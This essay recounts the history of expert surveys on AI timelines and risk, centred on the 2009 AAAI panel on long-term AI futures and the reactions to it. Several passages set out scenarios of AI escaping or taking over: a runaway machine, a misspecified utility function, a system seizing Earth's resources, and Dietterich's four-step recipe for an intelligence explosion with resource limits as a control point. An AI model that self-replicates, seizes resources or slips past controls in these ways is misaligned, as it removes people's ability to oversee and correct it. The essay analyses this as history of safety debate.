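The respondents barely changed their dates when the surveyors asked them to assume funding of $100 billion a year (or $1 billion, on forms with a typing error). Several thought that so much money would slow the work down. This answer was probably sincere, since they would have been the first to benefit from the money. Their dates deserve more caution, because people who expect a goal to take centuries seldom build a career on it.

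Goertzel and colleagues wrote that their findings broadly agreed with the AI@50 vote. That is hard to accept, since four-fifths of the AI@50 voters had chosen "more than 50 years" or "never". AI Impacts' *A summary of AI surveys* lists two more polls from the decade, and the answers across all four ranged widely.

| Poll | Who answered | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge, 2005 | People in technology | 26 | Median date 2085 |
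| AI@50, 2006 | People at a general AI conference | 123 | 19% within 50 years, 41% never |
| Klein, 2007 | Online volunteers, probably futurists | 888 | Median between 2030 and 2050 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | People at an AGI conference | 21 | Median date 2040 (Turing test) |

Differences in wording probably also contributed to the gap between AI@50 and AGI-09. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom put the same questions to four groups, and defined the machine as one that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date by which respondents gave such a machine a 50% chance of existing was 2040 among people from two AGI conferences and 2050 among the hundred most-cited authors in AI. That ten-year gap is much smaller than the one between AI@50 and AGI-09. However, only 29 of the hundred authors replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom they also invited, refused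 to answer because he thought the questionnaire was biased, and other sceptics may have stayed away for the same reason.

People who publish forecasts are a selected group too. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which covers forecasts going back decades, indicates that those who publish forecasts give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. A reader who followed the debate only in books and magazines would therefore have thought the experts more optimistic about timing than they were. The same data are evidence against Glenn Zorpette's suspicion that forecasters choose dates they can hope to live to see. If they did, older forecasters should predict shorter waits, but the correlation between age and predicted wait is almost zero (−0.017).

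Opinion has since moved towards the minority view at Dartmouth. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, well within the fifty years that most AI@50 voters had thought would not be enough.

### Doubt about the date was not doubt about the danger

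Researchers who thought the singularity was far off could still worry about it. Hofstadter doubted that it would come within two centuries, but he thought its consequences would be enormous, because humans would no longer be the highest sentient beings on the planet. Solomonoff expected smart machines soon, and the danger he saw was political, since computing gives individuals and governments a great deal of power that they can misuse. He told the college newspaper, The Dartmouth (*AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs*), that he often thought about how technology could make weapons easier to produce. He also hoped AI would help cure cancer and AIDS.

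In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial. None of the published results from the AI@50 poll concerns harm, but Müller and Bostrom printed only three of its 39 questions, and the others may have covered it.

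The AGI-09 surveyors asked their 21 respondents for the probability of an outcome bad for humanity if the first machine to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Four put it above 60 per cent whoever built the machine, and the other answers varied widely. Some respondents feared the machine itself, and others feared the people who would control it.

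The choice of respondents affected estimates of risk more than estimates of dates. In the 2012–13 survey, the AGI conference participants, who were the keenest to build human-level machines, gave an average probability of 24 per cent that such machines would lead to an existential catastrophe, while the most-cited authors gave 8 per cent. But no published poll from the 2000s shows what share of mainstream AI researchers thought superintelligence dangerous, so the evidence has to come from what individuals wrote.

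On 22 April 2006, Benjamin Kuipers, an established AI and robotics researcher then at the University of Texas, put a short page on his website titled *What about the Singularity?* (Kuipers, 2006). He wrote that on some days the technologies he worked with "scare the daylights out of me". He imagined that his laboratory built a human-level AI at noon on a Friday and went out to celebrate without switching it off. Electronic components are six to eight orders of magnitude faster than the brain's. If the machine thought a million times as fast as a person, then by noon on Monday it would have had 72 million hours, or more than 8,200 years, to decide what to do next. It might destroy humanity, perhaps by accident, or it might leave.

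Kuipers added that he did not worry about this much, because the machine would probably have gone insane from boredom. This is weak reassurance, because boredom is a human trait that a machine built for thinking need not share, as one of the AGI-09 respondents pointed out. Kuipers also noted that the brain makes up for its slow components by running a vast number of them at once. A laboratory that had only just managed to match the brain would be unlikely to have a million times more computing power to spare, which is a better reason to doubt the story.

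Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin whose main field was scientific visualisation, went further. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (October 2005), he called the book good but incomplete, and found it puzzling that Kurzweil set out dangerous scenarios for genetic engineering and nanotechnology but not for AI. Kurzweil's main reassurance was that AI would reflect human values "because it will be us". Hibbard asked which of us he meant. He argued that the rich and powerful would get the technology first, and that without regulation the gap in intelligence between people could grow wider than the gap between people and their pets.

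Hibbard wanted governments to regulate AI as they regulate other dangerous technologies. He also pointed out an inconsistency in Kurzweil's position. Kurzweil argued for an open market in AI, but that same month he and Joy had published a newspaper article against releasing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

They also disagreed about whether control was possible. Kurzweil conceded in the book that no purely technical strategy would work against a hostile AI, because a greater intelligence will always find a way around a lesser one's measures. Hibbard replied that designers could build the machine so that it did not want to get around them. He expected law-abiding AIs to help find and eliminate any machines that others built with different values. Hibbard's answer to the control problem was more direct than Kurzweil's, but it assumes that designers know how to give a machine the motives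 they intend.

### From the Singularity Summits to the textbook

Another group that worried about control was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit outside the academic field. It organised the Singularity Summits, annual public conferences that began in 2006, and established researchers spoke at them. Hofstadter spoke after Kurzweil at the first one, and the blog post *Is the singularity near?* (2006) counted him among the "less hostile" sceptics there. Brooks gave a keynote in 2007. According to IEET, he thought an AI was about as likely to emerge by accident as somebody was to build a Boeing 747 by accident in the back yard, and he suggested that people might not be clever enough to build an AI on purpose.

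KurzweilAI's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008* (2008) announced a line-up that included Minsky, the robotics pioneer Ruzena Bajcsy, Cynthia Breazeal of MIT and Dharmendra Modha of IBM, along with the sceptics Horgan and Zorpette. Modha's *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008) confirms that he and Breazeal spoke and that Zorpette moderated a discussion. The 2009 Summit, in New York, drew more than 800 people, who paid $498 for a weekend ticket. Myers's *Forbes* article *Machine Intelligence* (2009) highlighted speakers including Kurzweil, the software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram and the philosopher David Chalmers. Speaking at a Summit did not imply endorsement, as Brooks and Hofstadter show, but it does mean that some leading researchers thought the subject worth arguing about in public.

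Peter Norvig of Google was at the 2007 Summit too. He and Stuart Russell of Berkeley had written *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. In the *Philosophical Foundations* chapter of the second edition (2003), they told students that if AI was more likely to do harm than good, researchers had a moral duty to redirect their work. They listed six risks, including lost jobs and lost privacy, and the last was that success in AI "might mean the end of the human race".

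In the third edition, of 2009, that last risk received three and a half pages, while each of the others received a paragraph or two. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) reprints much of the passage. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the Singularity Institute, and was pleased with the attention.) Russell and Norvig described three ways in which an AI system might be more dangerous than ordinary software:

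- It might misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that is not happening and strikes back.
- Its designers might give it the wrong utility function, the measure of success that it tries to maximise. A machine told to minimise human suffering could conclude that it should kill everyone, since people always find some way to suffer.
- It might learn its way into behaviour that nobody intended. They considered this the most serious of the three, and unique to AI.

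Hibbard's proposal faces the second danger, and Russell and Norvig did not think designers could avoid it by giving a machine good values and fixing them permanently. A powerful machine built in 1800 with the morals of its time, they wrote, would now be fighting to bring back slavery. But a machine free to revise its values might reason that people kill insects because insect brains are primitive, and conclude that it may kill people for the same reason. They discussed the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, on how to design a "Friendly AI" that would not want to harm humans and would stay that way as it learned. They also repeated Minsky's warning that a program built to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved mathematical conjecture, might take over all of Earth's resources to build itself bigger computers.

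These thought experiments filled a few pages near the end of a very long textbook, but some 1,200 universities were using it by 2013, so the argument had a place in the ordinary training of AI researchers. Russell, who co-wrote the textbook, recalled in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the textbook's discussion of what would happen if AI succeeded had reached no firm conclusions, and that in 2010 the people who worried about the question were still mostly outsiders.

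## What did the AAAI panel conclude in 2009, and how has it been judged since?

In 2008, Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of AAAI, convened its panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI explained in the panel's terms of reference that media discussion and anxiety about AI, among scientists as well as the public, had made it worthwhile for the field to think harder about the long term. It asked the panel to consider what AI might achieve and when, including machines that surpass human intelligence. It also asked the panel to respond to fears of losing control of such machines, which it traced to Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's singularity and films.

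### How the panel worked

Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The 25 members, including the chairs, were established researchers such as Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, Barbara Grosz of Harvard and Andrew Ng of Stanford. Kurzweil, Vinge and the Singularity Institute were not on the panel, so the members read the case for an intelligence explosion without its proponents there to defend it. Wallach and Allen, who had just published a book on building moral decision-making into machines, remarked in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that nobody from the machine ethics community had attended either.

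The panel worked in three subgroups. David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago led the one on the pace of progress and human control, Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California the one on disruptive advances, and David Waltz of Columbia University the one on ethics and law. After several months of email and phone calls, 19 members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. On 15 July the chairs and six other members presented highlights at the field's main international conference, in Pasadena (IJCAI programme entry, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*, 2009). The chairs published an interim report in August.

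### "The low likelihood of the radical outcomes"

In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. McAllester's subgroup suggested that scientists tell the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explain why researchers felt comfortable, and turn attention to shorter-term problems.

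The members also agreed that researchers should look for better ways to understand and verify everything a complex computer system might do, to reduce unexpected behavior. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a clearer account of its possible forms. They expected technical work to show how likely each form was and what risks it carried. This fits poorly with the public message, because researchers who had not yet defined the event were poorly placed to reassure people about it. They may have thought every version far-fetched, but the chairs didn't estimate how likely any of them was or give any dates, though the terms of reference included timing.

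The chairs described the fear of losing control as a concern of "lay people" that science fiction had spread. They named Kurzweil as the leading utopian but pointed only to popular novels and films about robots for the opposite view. That was incomplete even in 2009, since Russell and Norvig's textbook also discussed the danger.

The work on nearer problems has held up better. Tambe's subgroup wanted more research on using AI to protect privacy, on passing control smoothly between people and machines, and on machines that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. It also considered criminals and hostile governments, whose malicious software might one day study a person or an organisation for a long time and then secretly do something damaging. The chairs knew of no such attack, but they recommended work on defences "in advance of evidence". They did not apply the same reasoning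 to the loss of control, presumably because they could picture such malware but not an intelligence explosion.

Waltz's subgroup asked who would be liable when an autonomous system did something harmful that nobody had foreseen, especially if the system chose medical treatments or targets for weapons. The subgroup also discussed machines that appear to care about people but have no feelings. Sixteen years later, AAAI's report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025) described fraudsters who use AI to change their faces during romantic video calls, and autonomous weapons that had "arrived in force". The report's references include a news article about a mother who alleges in a lawsuit that a chatbot led her son to kill himself.

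### The comparison with recombinant DNA

Asilomar was a symbolic choice because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different sources. Horvitz and Selman wrote that they had picked it mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". But they shared the biologists' aim of acting responsibly towards society, and hoped to produce a report as crisp and readable as theirs.

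Beyond that, the chairs stressed the differences. The biologists had faced an urgent problem, since they had recently learned to modify genes and had already placed a moratorium on some of the work. AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. Some panel members thought that only non-experts felt any urgency, and the chairs cited Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of it as an example. Slow progress is a good reason to think there is time to prepare, but it is weak evidence about how dangerous the eventual machines would be.

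In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman noted that the DNA experiments had posed immediate risks to laboratory staff and the public, and that physical containment and a ban on certain experiments had gone a long way towards dealing with them. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technologies would be much harder, since face recognition already existed and self-driving cars would need autonomous systems. On this account, AI is harder to contain than the DNA experiments were, which is a reason to start early even if progress is slow.

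### The headline and the subgroup's chair

Most people who heard of the panel heard of it from the press. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists coverage beginning with the *New York Times* story "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man" on 25 July 2009. *New Scientist* followed two days later with "Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?" The *Times* headline would have given readers nearly the opposite impression of what the panel's chairs reported the following month.

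The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, who knew several of the members, wrote in his blog post *The Singularity* (2009) that the *Times* article "read a bit like a bad science fiction story". But the post also makes the headline look less wrong, because McAllester, who led the subgroup on control, had told Fortnow that the singularity could happen in the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually.

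McAllester expected two milestones. The first was easy conversation between people and computers, which people would notice when automated help systems became genuinely helpful. The second, which he called the "AI Chain Reaction", was a computer repeatedly turning itself into a better one. He thought machines would need the second to do everything that people can do. Fortnow himself expected no singularity, because he believed that people reason in ways no computer ever will.

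At least one member of the panel therefore expected the singularity, despite the group's "overall skepticism", and the chairs did not report how many others agreed with him. McAllester later called a runaway process of this kind incredibly dangerous. He also argued that the early stages of human-level AI would be safe, and that researchers could use them to test ways of keeping later machines friendly. His first milestone has since arrived, and he was right about where people would notice it, since chatbots now answer many customers' questions.

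### Where was the argument?

Critics soon objected, fairly, that the panel had called the radical outcomes unlikely without publishing an argument. The chairs recommended "sharing the rationale" for scientists' comfort but did not explain it themselves. The remark about slow progress is the closest thing to a reason in the interim report.

A final report could have supplied one, but it seems never to have appeared. In 2012 the chairs reprinted the interim version in the book *Singularity Hypotheses*, and the abstract of Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2012) described the final report as not yet issued. In 2026 AAAI's page on the study included the chairs' report, the slides from Pasadena and a mention of the *Times* article, but nothing later.

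Itamar Arel, a machine learning researcher, and Vinge commented on the reprint. Arel thought the report reflected disappointment that the long-awaited breakthrough had not come. He argued that one might well come in the "not so distant future", and saw promise in deep learning, which processes data through many layers of artificial neurons. He wrote that researchers should assume, for the sake of argument, that human-level machines are possible and ask how long people would have before losing the ability to steer them. Dismissing such scenarios, he wrote, might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge's comment was milder. He agreed with the report that AI research is only part of a much larger effort and that better collaboration between people and machines matters, and he thought such collaboration was the best way to secure a good outcome. He did not address the panel's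 doubts about the singularity, which he had named.

Bill Hibbard, who had already criticised Kurzweil, also criticised the panel. In Hibbard (2010), *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, he granted that people might keep control of the machines, but asked which people would. Machines might serve dictators, or owners who no longer needed workers. He also extended his earlier warning about unequal access. Those with the largest artificial brains might come to speak languages that others could not learn, and the law might treat everyone else much as it treats children and animals. This is a serious gap in the panel's reassurance, since a machine that obeys its owner perfectly can still harm everyone else.

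*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) presents the panel as an example of experts doubting the danger, and warns that misplaced doubt deprives safety research of resources. It quotes the panel's doubts but omits the next sentence, in which the chairs call for more research on unexpected behaviour. Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark quoted both the doubts and the call for research in 2015, in a list of research priorities published in AAAI's magazine. They used the panel's recommendations to support work on keeping very capable machines under control.

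### What the members said later

The panel never replied to its critics as a body, but one member, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, gave his own reasons. He told the charity evaluator GiveWell that he saw no evidence that a chain reaction of self-improvement was likely, though he did not rule it out. GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), record his argument that most learning systems could not run indefinitely because their memory filled up. CALO, a military-funded digital assistant he had worked on in the 2000s, filled its disks in about a week. Few people had studied how a machine should forget. That was a real obstacle for the programs of the time, but a problem that few people have worked on may turn out to be easy.

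Dietterich also doubted that AI researchers were the right people to ask. He said the developers of jet propulsion were not necessarily well placed to tell whether others would use it to break speed records or to build bombers. If he was right, the panel members' eminence in AI was a weaker reason to trust their conclusions than it seemed. He remembered the panel's meeting as interesting but without many concrete results.

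A year later he went further. In Dietterich (2015), *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, he argued that nobody would set one off by accident, because a system would have to do four things over and over:

1. run experiments on the world, since pure reasoning seldom adds to scientific knowledge
2. discover new structure in problems, so that it can avoid calculations that grow exponentially with the size of the problem
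3. design new computers and algorithms that exploit this structure
4. give the new systems the autonomy and resources to do the same again

Dietterich considered everything up to the design of new systems safe and very useful. He saw the danger in letting systems reproduce autonomously. Nearly all the offspring would fail, but with enough attempts "we cannot rule out the possibility of an intelligence explosion". Some panel members had asked for this kind of definition in 2009, and it identifies the point at which people could intervene.

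Dietterich's remedy is less convincing. He proposed limiting the resources that a system can pass on, as engineers routinely do when they test a new device, and he thought the idea of machines talking their way past such limits suited fiction more than engineering. But engineers test a device in order to release it, and a company that profits from autonomous systems has a reason to loosen the limits. His other possible control point, regulating AI that designs AI, has also become harder to use. In 2015 he wrote that almost no existing system did such work, but by 2026 the leading companies relied on AI to help build its successors.

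Oregon State University quoted him as welcoming the "long-overdue attention" to AI's risks, although he still thought the biggest risk was that complex algorithms would sometimes fail.

Selman described a broader shift in his slides. He recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency, and that warnings from outside the field had struck members as alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear. For fifty years, researchers had written programs for planning and reasoning on the assumption that something else would supply the perception.

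The advance came from neural networks, whose core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman counted this as evidence for Moravec's view that hardware was what held AI back, which Holland had disputed at Stanford in 2000. He added that researchers had not predicted the advance and that many had given up on neural networks. This weakens the panel's argument from the field's slow progress. Selman's example of what machines still could not do came from another panel member, Oren Etzioni. Told that a large ball crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", a machine has to work out whether "it" means the ball or the table. Language models now handle such sentences routinely.

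Other panel members changed their views less. In 2015 Ng compared worrying about evil robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 Etzioni asked AAAI fellows when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, about two-thirds chose "more than 25 years" and a quarter said never. He concluded from this that experts saw no threat, but he had asked them only about timing.

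### The One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz concluded that a one-year panel was too short for the subject. In a founding memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), he set out a programme at Stanford University in which a new group of experts would report every five years for a century. He listed 18 topics, including loss of control of AI systems. The panel had called this unlikely, and Horvitz now asked whether it was possible, how it might happen and what research would help prevent it.

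He wrote that people's anxieties deserved an answer "even if they are unwarranted", but he expected the harm from delays in using AI, in hospitals for example, to continue to outweigh the concerns. He also worried that fear of losing control might slow or stop valuable research.

Grosz, who chaired the new study's standing committee, summarized the 2009 findings at a conference. Her summary in Grosz (2015), *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, included disagreement within the field about the loss of control, and technical surprises that might cause a jump in capabilities, with deep learning as her example. The interim report contains neither point in that form. She may have been recalling discussions that the chairs left out of the report, or describing the panel with six years of hindsight.

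### AAAI asks again

AAAI published the findings of another presidential panel in March 2025. As chair, AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, led 24 researchers. *Report on the future of AI research* (Smith, 2025) lists the 17 topics they covered, with separate chapters on safety and on AGI. Seven people had also served on the 2008–2009 panel: Dietterich, Etzioni, Horvitz, Alan Mackworth, Selman, Peter Stone and Tambe. Russell and Brooks, who had not served on the earlier panel, were also members.

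Unlike its predecessor, the panel surveyed the field. It received 475 responses, two-thirds of them from people in universities and about a fifth from students. According to the summary in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. 77 per cent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. A single survey cannot show a trend, although TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* describes "growing skepticism". The question about scaling also concerned a method, so respondents who thought AGI needed a new idea may still have expected it soon. All of them answered before the models of 2026 existed.

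Later surveys are a better test of the 2009 conclusion because they asked about the intelligence explosion directly. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technical progress, including progress in AI. In 2016, 2022 and 2023 the median respondent gave this argument a 41 to 60 per cent chance of being broadly correct. In 2023 the median estimate was a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of machines reaching human level, and a 60 per cent chance within thirty years. These researchers were far from certain, but they took the idea more seriously than the panel's public message had. Their answers barely changed between 2016 and 2023, so either opinion had shifted before 2016 or the panel had never represented the wider field.

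Russell and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon, who led the 2025 chapter on ethics and safety, offered an explanation for the field's earlier attitude. AI had gone through several "winters", in which funding and respect collapsed after researchers promised too much. Those who stayed in the field learned to leave speculation about the future to philosophers. This habit would have made a panel of senior researchers wary of dramatic claims, whether or not the claims were sound. Conitzer and Russell thought that some of the old speculation was no longer speculative, and that the field still lacked the technical means to deal with the risks. They listed several open research questions, including what early signs might warn that AI systems "are escaping human control".
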